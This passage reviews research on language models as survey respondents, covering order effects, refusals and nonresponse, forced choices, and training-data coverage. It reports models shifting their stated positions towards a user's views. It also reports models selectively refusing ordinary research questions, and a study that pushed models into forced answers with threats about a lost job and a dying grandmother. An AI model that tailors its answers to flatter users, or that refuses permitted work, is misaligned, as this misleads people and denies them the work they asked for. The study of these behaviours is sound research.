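Order effects would be less worrying if models had the same ones as people. A polling firm's own results contain some error from wording and order, and a model that reproduced that error might still match the poll. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, tested this with pairs of questions, most of them built from Pew items. In each pair, one version contained a change that earlier research had shown to affect people's answers. There were five kinds of change:

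- rewriting a choice between two statements as "Wouldn't you agree...?"
- swapping wording about what should be allowed for wording about what should be forbidden
- reversing the order of the options
- adding "don't know" to a scale that already has a middle option
- adding a middle option to a scale without one

Survey researchers use the term acquiescence for people's tendency to agree. In an example from *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), "Is the weather good?" can get different answers from "Is the weather good or bad?"

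As a control, Tjuatja and colleagues also scrambled some letters in the questions, which usually doesn't change people's answers. They collected 50 answers to each version from nine models: three sizes of Llama 2, their three chat versions, an instruction-tuned Llama 2 called Solar, and two versions of GPT-3.5. If a model behaved like a person, its answers would shift in the known direction under the five changes and stay the same when letters were scrambled.

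No model shifted in the human direction on all five changes, and scrambled letters significantly altered every model's answers. The base version of Llama 2 70B came closest to human behaviour, though scrambled letters still affected its answers to three of the five sets of questions. This is slight evidence against the idea that base models ignore content altogether, since a model that did so would not be expected to react to "forbidden" as people do.

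Tuning made the chat versions less sensitive than the base versions to changes known to affect people's answers, especially the two changes of wording, but more sensitive to scrambled letters, which barely affect people. Where scrambling had a significant effect on both models in a pair, the effect was larger for the chat model in 21 of 27 cases, and 68% larger on average.

Tjuatja and colleagues attribute the difference to RLHF, partly because Solar, which had only instruction tuning, showed no clear change from its base model. But Llama 2's chat models also had instruction tuning, with different data from Solar's, so the effects of the two stages are hard to separate. The researchers also did not give their altered questions to people. They relied on earlier studies for which way people's answers should move, and did not compare the size of the effects.

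Two further results count against treating a model as a survey respondent. People who are sure of their opinions tend to be harder to sway with wording, but the models showed no such consistent pattern. A high similarity score also did not guarantee human-like reactions. The two versions of GPT-3.5 were almost equally similar to the American public but reacted to the changes very differently.

### Order and wording in newer models

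Small and medium-sized tuned models from 2024 still had large order effects. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine tuned models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, each in twelve versions and 25 times per version. All nine models chose the first option more often when the list was reversed so that it came last. The smallest increase was 5%, and the largest, for Llama 3.1 8B, was more than twentyfold. People also favour later options when an interviewer reads the list aloud, but on paper they tend to favour those near the top.

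Larger models generally gave more stable answers. Reversing the options left the answers completely unchanged on 69% of questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 50% for Llama 3.3 70B, but on none for Llama 3.2 1B. Even the largest models were sensitive to paraphrasing, so a finding that holds when the options are reordered may still depend on the question's wording. For eight of the nine models, the most disruptive change was paraphrasing the question and reversing the options together. Most models were also less stable on longer scales.

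No single correction fits every model, because they favour different positions. In *SCOPE* (2025), ChatGPT and Llama models most often favoured the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro clearly preferred the third. Some researchers check only the original and reversed orders, as *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* does with its rating scales. Reversing a five-point scale leaves the middle option in the middle, so this check does not remove the effect of a preference for that position. Using every order would remove it, but the model would then see scales such as "very important, not at all important, rather important", which pollsters would not show to respondents.

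Recent large models seem much less affected by answer order, at least when the choice is simple. The 43 tuned models in Aldahoul and colleagues' study gave largely the same answers when the researchers shuffled the options, except for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asked recent models for verdicts 33 times per item, across two orders of the options. Listing a verdict first raised the chance of choosing it by only 2.1 percentage points, and in 82.7% of cases a model gave the same verdict all 33 times. The exception was GPT-5 mini, whose answers to follow-up questions shifted with order by up to 23 points, towards the first option in one format and the last in another. These were not opinion-survey items, so the results show that strong order effects are no longer inevitable, but not that they are absent from surveys.

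Newer tuned models tend to concentrate their answers on too few options rather than split them evenly. In *Prompts to Proxies* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash answered each question in a Pew survey 300 times as an average American adult. The entropy of its answers averaged 0.016, where 0 means every answer is identical. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) reports a milder case on a five-point personality scale. Without a persona, 60% of the models' answers fell on the midpoint and none on the second or fourth options. The entropy was 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for people and 2.32 for a perfectly even split. Jang and colleagues also found that tuned models tend to collapse to a single answer.

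These results seem to contradict the finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that tuned models' answers are more evenly spread than people's. The difference probably comes from averaging over the order of the options. If a model's confident answer changes with the order, its answers look concentrated in any one order but spread out in the average, whereas an answer that stays the same looks concentrated in both. More recent evidence suggests that large current models often give the same answer in every order, and the even-split explanation does not apply in those cases.

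### Which findings stand

Nearly even answers would match moderates and low-income people well and people over 65 poorly, which is the pattern the base models show. Their rankings of American groups are therefore not evidence of shared opinion. The link between closer matches and more divided opinion also appeared across countries, which gives more reason to doubt that base Llama 2's match with Nigerians reflects shared opinion.

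There is stronger evidence that some base models lean in a particular direction. Llama 3.1 70B's base version leaned Democratic on the 2022 election questions, while random answers would have put it near the middle. Most of the base models that Ceron and colleagues tested took stances in line with their training text, which would not happen if they answered without any preference. Some base models therefore have political leanings, even if their similarity scores don't reliably show who shares them.

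Tuned models still lean towards liberals over conservatives when the answer order is shuffled. The lean also appears on a scale that ignores the spread of answers, and the two groups are about equally far from an even split. The shift towards richer and better-educated people is less certain because a narrower spread of answers could have produced part of it.

Liu and colleagues' rankings of countries held up when the answer options were shuffled. Ryan and colleagues' evidence that tuning itself moved models towards American opinion is less secure, because it comes from small models, which often show large order effects.

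## Refusals, missing answers and forced choices

Tuned models still lean liberal when researchers reorder the answer options, but that check covers only the answers the researchers kept. Some people skip a question or don't respond to the survey at all, and models often write that they have no opinion. Most comparisons exclude both kinds of nonresponse.

### Why a low response rate need not mean a large bias

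Pew's February 2026 survey, with its cumulative response rate of 3%, can look hopeless. But the response rate is only half of what determines the error:

bias = nonresponse rate × (respondents' mean − nonrespondents' mean)

The population mean is the average of the respondents' mean and the nonrespondents' mean, weighted by the size of each group. The respondents' mean therefore differs from the population mean by the gap between the two groups' means, multiplied by the nonrespondents' share of the population.

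If 3% of people answer a survey, and 60% of them support a policy compared with 58% of everyone else, the bias is 0.97 × 2, or 1.9 percentage points. If 70% of people answer another survey, and support is 60% among them and 40% among the rest, the bias is 0.30 × 20, or 6 points. The second survey's bias is about three times as large, despite its much higher response rate.

A low response rate still matters, because it makes the bias almost as large as the gap between respondents and nonrespondents. If the two groups in the 3% survey differed by 20 points, the estimate would be off by 19.4 points. The gap can also vary between questions in the same survey. People who distrust strangers may be less willing to join a panel, which would bias a question about trust more than one about breakfast. Pollsters rarely know the nonrespondents' mean, so they rely on weighting to shrink the gap. The World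 Values Survey's minimum sample size doesn't reduce this bias, since it limits only sampling error.

Skipped questions usually cause less bias. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with respondents to the European Social Survey on 47 questions about values. The average respondent answered 45.4 of them. People most often skipped the question about their position on a left–right scale, which 14.9% left unanswered. Even if those people differed from the rest by 20 points, leaving them out would bias the result by only 3 points.

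"Don't know" is harder to classify, because it can express real uncertainty or a wish to end the conversation. Durmus and colleagues treat it as an ordinary option where a question lists it, so a model must also match the share of people who chose it. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* removes "refused" but keeps "not sure", which Pew offered in questions such as one about white people darkening their skin for a Halloween costume.

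### What deleting a refusal does to the result

Suppose a model puts 60% of its probability on refusing, 36% on "support" and 4% on "oppose". The usual procedure drops the refusal and rescales the rest, so the published figure is 36/40, or 90% support. Without an assumption about how the refused 60% would split, support could be anywhere from 36%, if all of it went to "oppose", to 96%, if all of it went to "support".

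The nonresponse formula gives the error for any assumption in between. If the 60% who refused would have split evenly, true support would be 66%, and the published figure of 90% would be too high by 0.60 × (90 − 50), or 24 points.

An error of that size can change which group the model seems to resemble. Suppose 85% of city residents and 55% of rural residents support the policy. At 90% support, the model's Wasserstein similarity is 0.95 with city residents and 0.65 with rural residents. At 66%, it is 0.81 with city residents and 0.89 with rural residents. The model stays closer to city residents only if more than 57% of the refused share would have been "support".

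Pew can defend its survey against the same worst-case reasoning, even though 97% of the target population is missing, because it can compare its respondents with census figures and the missing people presumably have views. It is less clear that a model has a hidden answer behind its refusal. If its developer tuned it to decline such questions, the refusal is itself the result, and the most informative report is 60/36/4. The 90% figure shows only which side the model favors when it takes one.

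### Refusal rates depend on the prompt

In the 2023 OpinionQA test, models rarely refused to answer, and some tuned models refused only 1–2% of the time. The refusal rate was the probability on the letter for "refused" as a share of the probability on all the answer letters, so a refusal written out in words would not count. This measure probably missed few refusals by OpenAI's tuned models, because *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* reports that models tuned on human feedback put notably more of their probability on the letters. Some other models put only about 30% of their probability on the letters on average.

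The tuned models in that test refused less often than the base models and came closest to the human rate. But a base model that spreads its probability over five answer letters with little regard to content will assign up to a fifth of it to the refusal letter, so the difference doesn't show that tuning makes models more forthcoming.

Models' written answers give very different results from their first-letter probabilities. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) put 414 OpinionQA questions on public issues to six tuned models and compared each model's most probable first letter with the answer it wrote. Llama 2 7B Chat refused to answer up to 51.4% of the time, while the 70-billion-parameter version refused less than 10% of the time. Most models refused more often when told only to select one option than when told to start with a letter.

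The small Llama model's first letter and written answer disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases, many of which involved no refusal. When the prompt contained a sample answer, "C", the 70-billion-parameter model's most probable first letter was C about 85% of the time. When the prompt instead gave no sample and told the model to start with a letter, that letter was C 32% of the time. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were more robust than first letters to changes in the prompt.

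Even a model that chooses a letter may then retract it. In an example from Durmus and colleagues, the Anthropic model answered the question about sex between unmarried adults with "depends on the situation", then added that as an AI system it does not make moral judgements. A letter-probability score counts the choice and ignores the disclaimer.

Newer models differ greatly in how often they take a side on policy questions. In their voter study, Aldahoul and colleagues put 92 such questions to each model under several prompts. The table gives the percentage of questions on which a model answered "support" or "oppose" under both the prompt named and the original "pretend you are a U.S. voter" prompt. On the rest, the model refused or gave some other reply under at least one of the two prompts.

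| Model | As a voter, reworded | No role | "As an LLM" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 97.8 | 97.8 | 76.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 89.5 | 76.1 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.2 | 35.9 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58.0 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | 18.8 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Asking models to pretend to be voters clearly makes some of them answer questions they would otherwise decline, but Gemini 3.1 Pro took no sides under the reworded voter prompts either. GLM 5 Turbo ranked among the most liberal models in the voter exercise, but it gave usable answers to fewer than one in five questions when the prompt was slightly reworded. Its rank may depend on only a few answers, or on one particular phrasing.

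Nonresponse also affects the study's check on its prompts. The check left out ten models that took a side on fewer than half the questions under at least one prompt, and these are the models most likely to show a change. When Aldahoul and colleagues include these models and count refusals as changed answers, average agreement falls from 0.72 to 0.62 without a role and from 0.62 to 0.53 "as an LLM".

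### Refusals by topic and by user

Models refuse some topics much more than others, so deleting the refusals can favour some groups rather than just add noise. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models political prompts together with a biography of the user. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the prompts about abortion, but only 4.5% of those about Gaza and 2.5% of those about Ukraine. Abortion was also the most refused topic for Gemini (30%) and GPT-6 Luna (17%). Llama models refused mostly on Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine, and rarely on climate, healthcare or gun control.

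In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) treats refusal as a result in its own right. In 7,500 conversations with six tuned systems, a scripted user either revealed a view over several turns or revealed nothing, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two of the tested systems, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also judged the replies, but the main results held with either judge alone. The study counted a balanced summary as a refusal if the system gave no view of its own, which is a broader definition than most studies use.

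| System | Refused on abortion, user revealed nothing | Refused on abortion, all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 76% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 78% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% |

These rates are hard to reconcile with the result for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which took a side on 97.8% of the voter study's questions even when answering "as an LLM". The two Claude models are different releases, but the format probably matters more. The voter study asked for a single word, while Timoneda's systems could answer at any length.

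On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave firm answers to every user. A control question about pineapple on pizza also drew far fewer refusals from most of them. (Timoneda describes refusal there as close to zero, which is true of GPT, Claude and Grok, but the table has Gemma at 27% and Mistral at 58%. The judges often disagreed about those two.)

Selective refusal can distort a similarity score even if every answer a model gives is accurate. Suppose a model declines to take a side on abortion but affirms the scientific consensus on climate change. If a researcher drops the abortion questions, climate counts for more in the average, and the model would look more liberal because its climate answers are closer to Democrats'. Rescaling keeps the abortion questions in, but their scores then depend on the small share of probability the model gave to the two sides. None of these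 studies measures how much either effect changes a published ranking.

The European comparison, *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, left two important questions out of its main analysis because at least one model completely refused each of them. One was the left–right question, and the other asked whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. Survey respondents also skipped these two questions most often.

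Refusals also vary with the user. In Timoneda's test, Claude took a position on abortion in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Strongly conservative users received 48 of the 65 answers in which it took a position. An analyst who deleted the refusals and averaged the rest as "Claude's view of abortion" would mostly be measuring how it answers strongly conservative users.

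Scoring refusals as neutral is no safer than deleting them. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), Grok's positions on abortion averaged about 4 with strong liberals and almost 0 with strong conservatives when refusals were deleted. This makes Grok look firmly opposed to abortion. Counting refusals in the same conversations as 5 keeps its average near 5 for everybody, which makes it look centrist.

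Timoneda also computed worst-case limits, like the 36-to-96 range above, for how far a system's position moves towards the user's with each step on a five-step scale of user views. GPT's estimate was 0.79 points, with limits of 0.32 and 1.08. DeepSeek's was larger, at 1.53, but its limits were −2.04 and 2.76, so we can't tell from the data alone whether it moves towards its users or away from them. The same was true of every system except GPT. Under the milder assumption that a change in the user's views can only make a system more willing to answer, or only less willing, the limits do show movement towards the user for most of these systems, though not for Claude.

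Synthetic respondents can also go missing selectively. When *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models answer a survey about abortion as 627 personas, Llama 3.1 8B refused for 8% to 10% of them in each run, and no other model refused. Llama failed at least once for 75% of personas whose race was "other" but for only 8.1% of white personas, so dropping the failures would make the panel whiter. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), missing answers depended on the model and on the information in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, often gave no usable answer in most of the conditions about fracking.

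Refusals can also remove whole models from an analysis. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how favourably voters saw the 2024 presidential candidates. Claude 3 Haiku refused to do this for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump, and the paper warns that the remaining models may be unusually confident.

All this evidence comes from tuned models, so it does not prove that tuning caused the selectivity. The best direct evidence comes from *The Neutral Mask*, in which Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning. The base version continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The tuned version called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and listed arguments on each side. Both versions gave similar advice on cooking a steak. So tuning did teach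 this model to respond differently to political topics, which fits the rise in neutral answers that Osman and colleagues found in three other pairs of base and tuned models. Meta used both instruction tuning and DPO on this model, and Tam's comparison cannot separate their effects.

### What developers say about neutrality

Some developers now publicly state how their models should handle politics. Timoneda considers two documents the most explicit. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec covers political topics under the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". In a November 2025 post on political even-handedness, Anthropic scores its own and competing models on how evenly they treat opposing requests and how often they refuse.

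Both companies test for this by varying the slant of the request. OpenAI writes each of about 500 prompts in five versions, and Anthropic uses paired prompts that ask for opposing positions. According to Timoneda, neither document covers cases where the model has inferred the user's politics from the conversation, which is where Claude's uneven refusals appeared.

Similar aims have not produced similar behaviour. GPT-5.5 took a position on abortion in 93% of its answers, and those positions ranged from 8.4 with strong liberals to 4.8 with strong conservatives. Claude Opus 4.8 almost always declined. A company's commitment to neutrality is therefore a poor guide to whether its model will answer a survey question. (xAI, by contrast, presented Grok as an alternative to assistants it considered too "woke", and the few positions Grok took on abortion were conservative.)

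Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a refusal comes from tuning, from hidden instructions that the developer adds to each conversation, or from a separate filter. Gemma's refusals, however, almost certainly come from its training, because it refused all 900 times when Timoneda ran it on local machines, outside Google's own service.

### Forced choices and free text

Researchers can avoid missing answers by forcing the model to choose one of the listed options. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that ten of twelve earlier studies using the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, had done this. The test has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option.

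Ten tuned models took the test without being forced to pick an option. Zephyr and three GPT models never picked one, and a fourth GPT model did so once. Llama 2 7B Chat picked one 6.5% of the time, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95% said that the model could not express an opinion, 63% argued both sides, and only 6% refused to answer at all. Most of the replies that a survey would record as nonresponse were therefore substantive but did not fit any of the answer options.

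The researchers then pressed the models to choose an answer, going as far as to warn that the questioner would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly chose one, GPT-4 hardly ever did, and Llama 2 stopped answering once the threats began. Which models end up in a forced-choice study therefore depends partly on how much pressure the researcher applies.

The last experiment replaced the four options with writing tasks, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the proposition. GPT-3.5 reversed its usual multiple-choice answer on 19 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 23. Every reversal went from agreeing to disagreeing. On economic questions, about two-thirds of the changes moved to the right.

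The essay prompts also demanded a clear stance, so the essays should not be treated as the models' free opinions. They differed from the test in format. Since all the reversals ran in one direction, the models may have tended to agree with a proposition on a form and to argue against it in an essay. If so, the apparent move to the right would depend on how many of the test's propositions are worded in a left-wing way. Later work has not settled the matter. *GYROval* (2026) notes that researchers agree that forced choices change models' answers but disagree about the direction.

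Tam suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may be an artefact of forcing a choice, since the tuned Llama wrote balanced text whenever it could. This is partly right, because a forced-choice test cannot distinguish a model that favours liberal policies from one that would decline to choose if allowed but picks the liberal option when forced. However, the format does not explain why so many models pick the same side, and a weaker lean also appeared in free text, in the ChatGPT conversations that Aldahoul and colleagues re-ran.

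More recent tests with open-ended requests also find much neutral text and little refusal. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models write about 107 issues from the 2026 Swedish election. When the requests were worded neutrally, most of GPT's texts were neutral or ambivalent on 77 issues. Grok mostly supported the proposition on 50 issues and DeepSeek on 38. No model mostly refused or mostly argued against the proposition on any issue. The propositions pointed in various political directions, so supporting one does not necessarily mean leaning left.

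Even a writing request doesn't necessarily show what opinion a model would offer on its own. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compared writing requests with other kinds of request to GPT 5.4 mini. The writing requests consistently produced more one-sided text, which the study attributes mostly to instruction-following. In the other tasks, the model's replies still shifted towards the user's stated view, but only within limits that depended on the topic. On military operations, for instance, its replies consistently opposed whoever had started them.

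## Coverage: who is missing from training text and from surveys

Coverage error comes from people a survey could not have selected, while nonresponse comes from people who were selected but did not answer. To look for coverage error in a base model, a researcher has to pick a reference population, such as American adults, and find out which of them wrote any of the training text, how much each wrote, and whether those who wrote little or nothing hold different opinions from the rest. The training text was not designed as a sample, and developers change its makeup further when they filter it.

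### Who writes the text

Web pages rarely say much about their authors, so Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites from Common Crawl. Organisations ran three-quarters of the sites. Of the 2.6 million sites run by individuals, 1.1 million belonged to people who said they had a role in the arts, sport or media, such as artist, writer, photographer or musician. Most of the sites with an identifiable location were in the United States or the United Kingdom.

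Much web text therefore does not express an individual's opinion in the pollster's sense. The method also misses people who write only on forums and social media, so these figures describe only people with websites.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a training collection made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Computers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages they sampled. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Hosting is a crude guide to where a page was written, since a newspaper in Lagos may rent a server in Virginia. When Lucy and colleagues located websites by the sites' own descriptions, India came third, so the hosting figures probably understate its presence.

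The text is also recent. Dodge and colleagues estimate that 92% of C4's pages date from 2011 to 2019, which fits the finding that models match recent opinion better than older opinion.

The views in a training collection can depend on who selects the text as well as on who writes it. For GPT-2, OpenAI gathered pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, so Reddit users selected articles mostly written by others. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined a public replica of this collection and found that 1% of its web domains supplied 75% of the documents, with British and American news sites at the top. They cite 2016 figures in which 71% of Reddit's users were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% called themselves liberal, compared with 19% who called themselves conservative.

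### What filters remove

Developers discard most of the text they collect. The filter for GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), scored each page by its resemblance to Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and books, and was more likely to keep pages with high scores.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools, or from areas that were urban, had more expensive homes or had more college graduates. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, which is awkward for anyone hoping to learn what people think, because people often state opinions in the first person. (The schools all used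 the same website template, so they are not a random sample.)

Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters on the websites in their dataset. Discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of pages on a filter like GPT-3's removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents'. Keeping only the top tenth kept 38% of news correspondents' pages. Pages from people in less prestigious occupations generally scored slightly lower, but most filters kept individuals' pages more often than institutions'.

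Language filters had a clearer geographical effect. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, though all the pages had already passed a first test for English. Some pages contained passages in two languages, while others had local names that the filter misclassified as another language. Asian pages still scored lowest after the researchers allowed for differences in topic.

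Filtering with word lists can unintentionally remove a group's text. C4's makers dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities and sexual terms. Dodge and colleagues estimate that this removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in English associated with Hispanic Americans, compared with 6.2% in English associated with white Americans. They assigned the dialects with a model trained on tweets, so the figures are rough for longer documents, but the differences are large.

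Newer filters use different examples of good text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes one whose positive examples are synthetic instructions with replies and top-scoring answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so Reddit votes still help define quality. The training data for *Apertus* (2025), an open model, included web collections selected for educational content and was filtered for consent, personal information and toxicity. An angry post about immigration may do badly under rules like these even if it expresses a common view.

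None of this shows how far filtering changes a model's opinions. The closest evidence comes from Ceron and colleagues, who classified samples of documents from four collections used to train base models and found that about 5.4% had a clear political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all four collections, by factors of between 1.66 and 2.55. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

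The four collections differed in how heavily their makers had filtered them, yet the stances expressed in them on eight policy issues were nearly the same, with an average correlation of 0.96. Filtering seems to have changed the strength of some stances but not their direction. Because all four collections had some filtering, the comparison cannot show what unfiltered web text would look like.

### A tiny correlation in a very large sample

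A developer might hope that trillions of words make up for an uneven mix of writers. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why size is a poor remedy. For any sample from a finite population, random or not, the error of the sample average is

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population included in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, and ρ is the correlation between being included and holding the opinion. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that the identity is exact for an unweighted average. It rearranges the error algebraically and requires no assumptions about how people came to be included.

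Suppose a population splits evenly on a question, so σ is 0.5. Suppose also that a dataset includes 1% of the population and ρ is 0.005. The square root of 0.99/0.01 is 9.95, so the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points.

In this example, a correlation of only 0.005 means that the dataset includes 1.05% of the people who support the policy and 0.95% of those who oppose it. The dataset therefore shows 52.5% support instead of the true 50%.

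A random sample of 400 people has a typical error of the same size, because 0.5/√400 is also 0.025. For American voters in 2016, 1% was about 2.3 million people, and their answers would give an estimate no more accurate than one from 400 people chosen at random. An analyst who treated the 2.3 million as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.06 points, and the true figure would lie far outside it. With the same f and ρ, a population ten times larger would give ten times as much data but the same 2.5-point error.

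The table shows other combinations for an evenly divided population.

| Share included (f) | Correlation (ρ) | Error, percentage points | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 2.5 | 400 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 24.9 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.005 | 0.25 | 40,000 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 2.5 | 400 |

Random selection solves the problem by keeping ρ close to zero. In a random sample of the roughly 140 million people who voted in 2016, ρ would typically be below 0.0001. When people select themselves, nothing keeps ρ that small. No one can estimate ρ from the sample alone, because it depends on the people who are missing.

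### Why a model is only loosely like such a sample

Meng's identity describes an average over people, but a base model continues one particular document. If a question about farm subsidies appears in a transcript of a rural radio phone-in, the model will draw on different patterns than if it appeared in a student newspaper, so no single f or ρ applies to both cases.

Most documents also take no position on any given survey question, and authors contribute anything from a sentence to thousands of pages. The identity therefore cannot be used to calculate how many points a model is off by, but it does give a reason to doubt that adding more text from the same kinds of source would correct the mix.

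Because a model's answers also depend on the prompt, it can still imitate a group that is scarce in its training text. A few million words by retired miners might be enough for a model to imitate them when prompted, even if those words hardly affect its default answers. A group that publishes nothing is worse off, because the model can learn about its members only from what other people write about them.

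The correlation of 0.88 that Ceron and colleagues found between models' stances and their training text does not show whether the choice of text changes a model's answers. The collections agree so closely with one another that a model would probably correlate almost as well with one it had never been trained on. A better test would be to change the training text and see whether the answers change too.

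In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) did this with BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. BERT's original training text was Wikipedia and a collection of books. The researchers trained separate copies further, each on a week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio. They turned Pew questions into sentences with a gap, such as one saying that closing most businesses was [blank]. They then measured how far the news had raised the probability of "necessary" or "unnecessary", counting synonyms of each, and compared each copy's scores with the answers of people who named the same outlet as their main news source.

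The scores correlated with the audiences' answers at 0.458, compared with 0.274 for BERT without the extra training. The method worked better for audiences who followed the news closely, and it was still predictive after the researchers controlled for age, education, race and sex. The copy trained on Fox gave more weight than the CNN copy to the answer that the virus was a minor threat. However, the main correlation combines all the outlets and questions, so part of the improvement may come from learning about the pandemic in general rather than about differences between audiences.

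Results for consumer confidence were much weaker, with an overall correlation of 0.104. The correlation was 0.376 for questions about how the national economy had been doing, but negative for questions about people's own past finances. That makes sense, since people know their own finances without reading the news.

Chu and colleagues caution that they did not show that the news caused the audiences' opinions, because people also choose outlets that suit them. They did show that the text changed the model's answers, because they chose the text themselves. But the model was small and was trained on a narrow selection of text. A filter that slightly alters a corpus of trillions of words may have a much weaker effect.

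### Skewed samples of people against models

Leaving people out also distorts human samples, so a fair test compares the error from a poor sample with that from a model. In *Synthetic social data*, Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025) compared six models' answers to 15 World Values Survey questions with those of respondents in Argentina, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used persona prompting, giving each model an age, sex, country, education and social class, and asked the questions in the local language. The questions covered hardship, living standards, economic views and what is essential to democracy.

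The average answers differed significantly in 94.4% of the 90 comparisons between a model and people on a question. This doesn't show that the differences were large, because with thousands of answers even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The researchers then drew small random samples from the survey's own respondents and checked how often a sample's average was closer than the model's to the full survey's average.

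| People in the sample | Sample closer than the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% |
| 2 | 60.8% |
| 16 | over 86% |
| 128 | 97.6% |

If answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2.5, the average of two people's answers typically misses the population average by more than a point. The models did worse than such samples most of the time, so their own averages must often have been off by at least that much.

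The researchers next replaced the random samples with samples drawn from a single demographic group, such as men with a particular level of education. The average answers of most of these groups were also closer to those of the whole population than the models' answers were. Some groups had only three members, so their individual results mean little, but the overall pattern does not depend on them.

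The test gave the human samples an advantage because they came from the World Values Survey, which was also the benchmark. Anyone the survey had missed was missing from both. An online poll that recruited its own respondents would not have had this advantage. The test also covers only average answers from simulated respondents. Models often do better when asked directly for a population's percentages, so the result does not show the limit of what models can estimate.

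### Who is outside the reference surveys

The survey figures used as a benchmark also contain errors. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, advise researchers to state a benchmark's population, weighting and precision so that readers can tell the survey's errors from the model's.

Pew's panel leaves out people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes, as well as the estimated 2% to 10% of the population missing from the postal address file. As with nonresponse, the bias from such a gap is the share of people missing multiplied by the difference between their answers and those of the people covered. If the people missing from the file differed by 20 points on some question, the bias would be between 0.4 and 2 points.

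Surveys also exclude people through the languages and response methods they offer. In a survey described by Pew Research Center (2026), 9,464 panelists answered online and 286 by live telephone interview, all of them in English or Spanish. SSRS's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey* (2026), conducted for Pew, draws on the same address file but also offers a paper questionnaire, which 2,694 of its 5,511 respondents used. Many of them could no doubt have gone online, but a panel run mostly online may have trouble attracting some people who would fill in a paper form.

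The survey and the training text may well miss some of the same people. An American who reads only Vietnamese cannot take part in Pew's survey and probably contributes little to a mostly English training collection. Pew's figures for Asian Americans therefore describe those who can answer in English or Spanish, and an English-language model may be most likely to match the views of these same people. If so, a similarity score would overstate how well the model matches Asian Americans as a whole, and the data would not show the error.

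Coverage in the World Values Survey is harder to judge. Ivetta and colleagues describe the same procedure for every country, a random sample of adults stratified by characteristics such as region and degree of urbanisation. Coverage can still differ between countries, because interviewers in some may have to avoid a war zone or may lack a questionnaire in a minority language.

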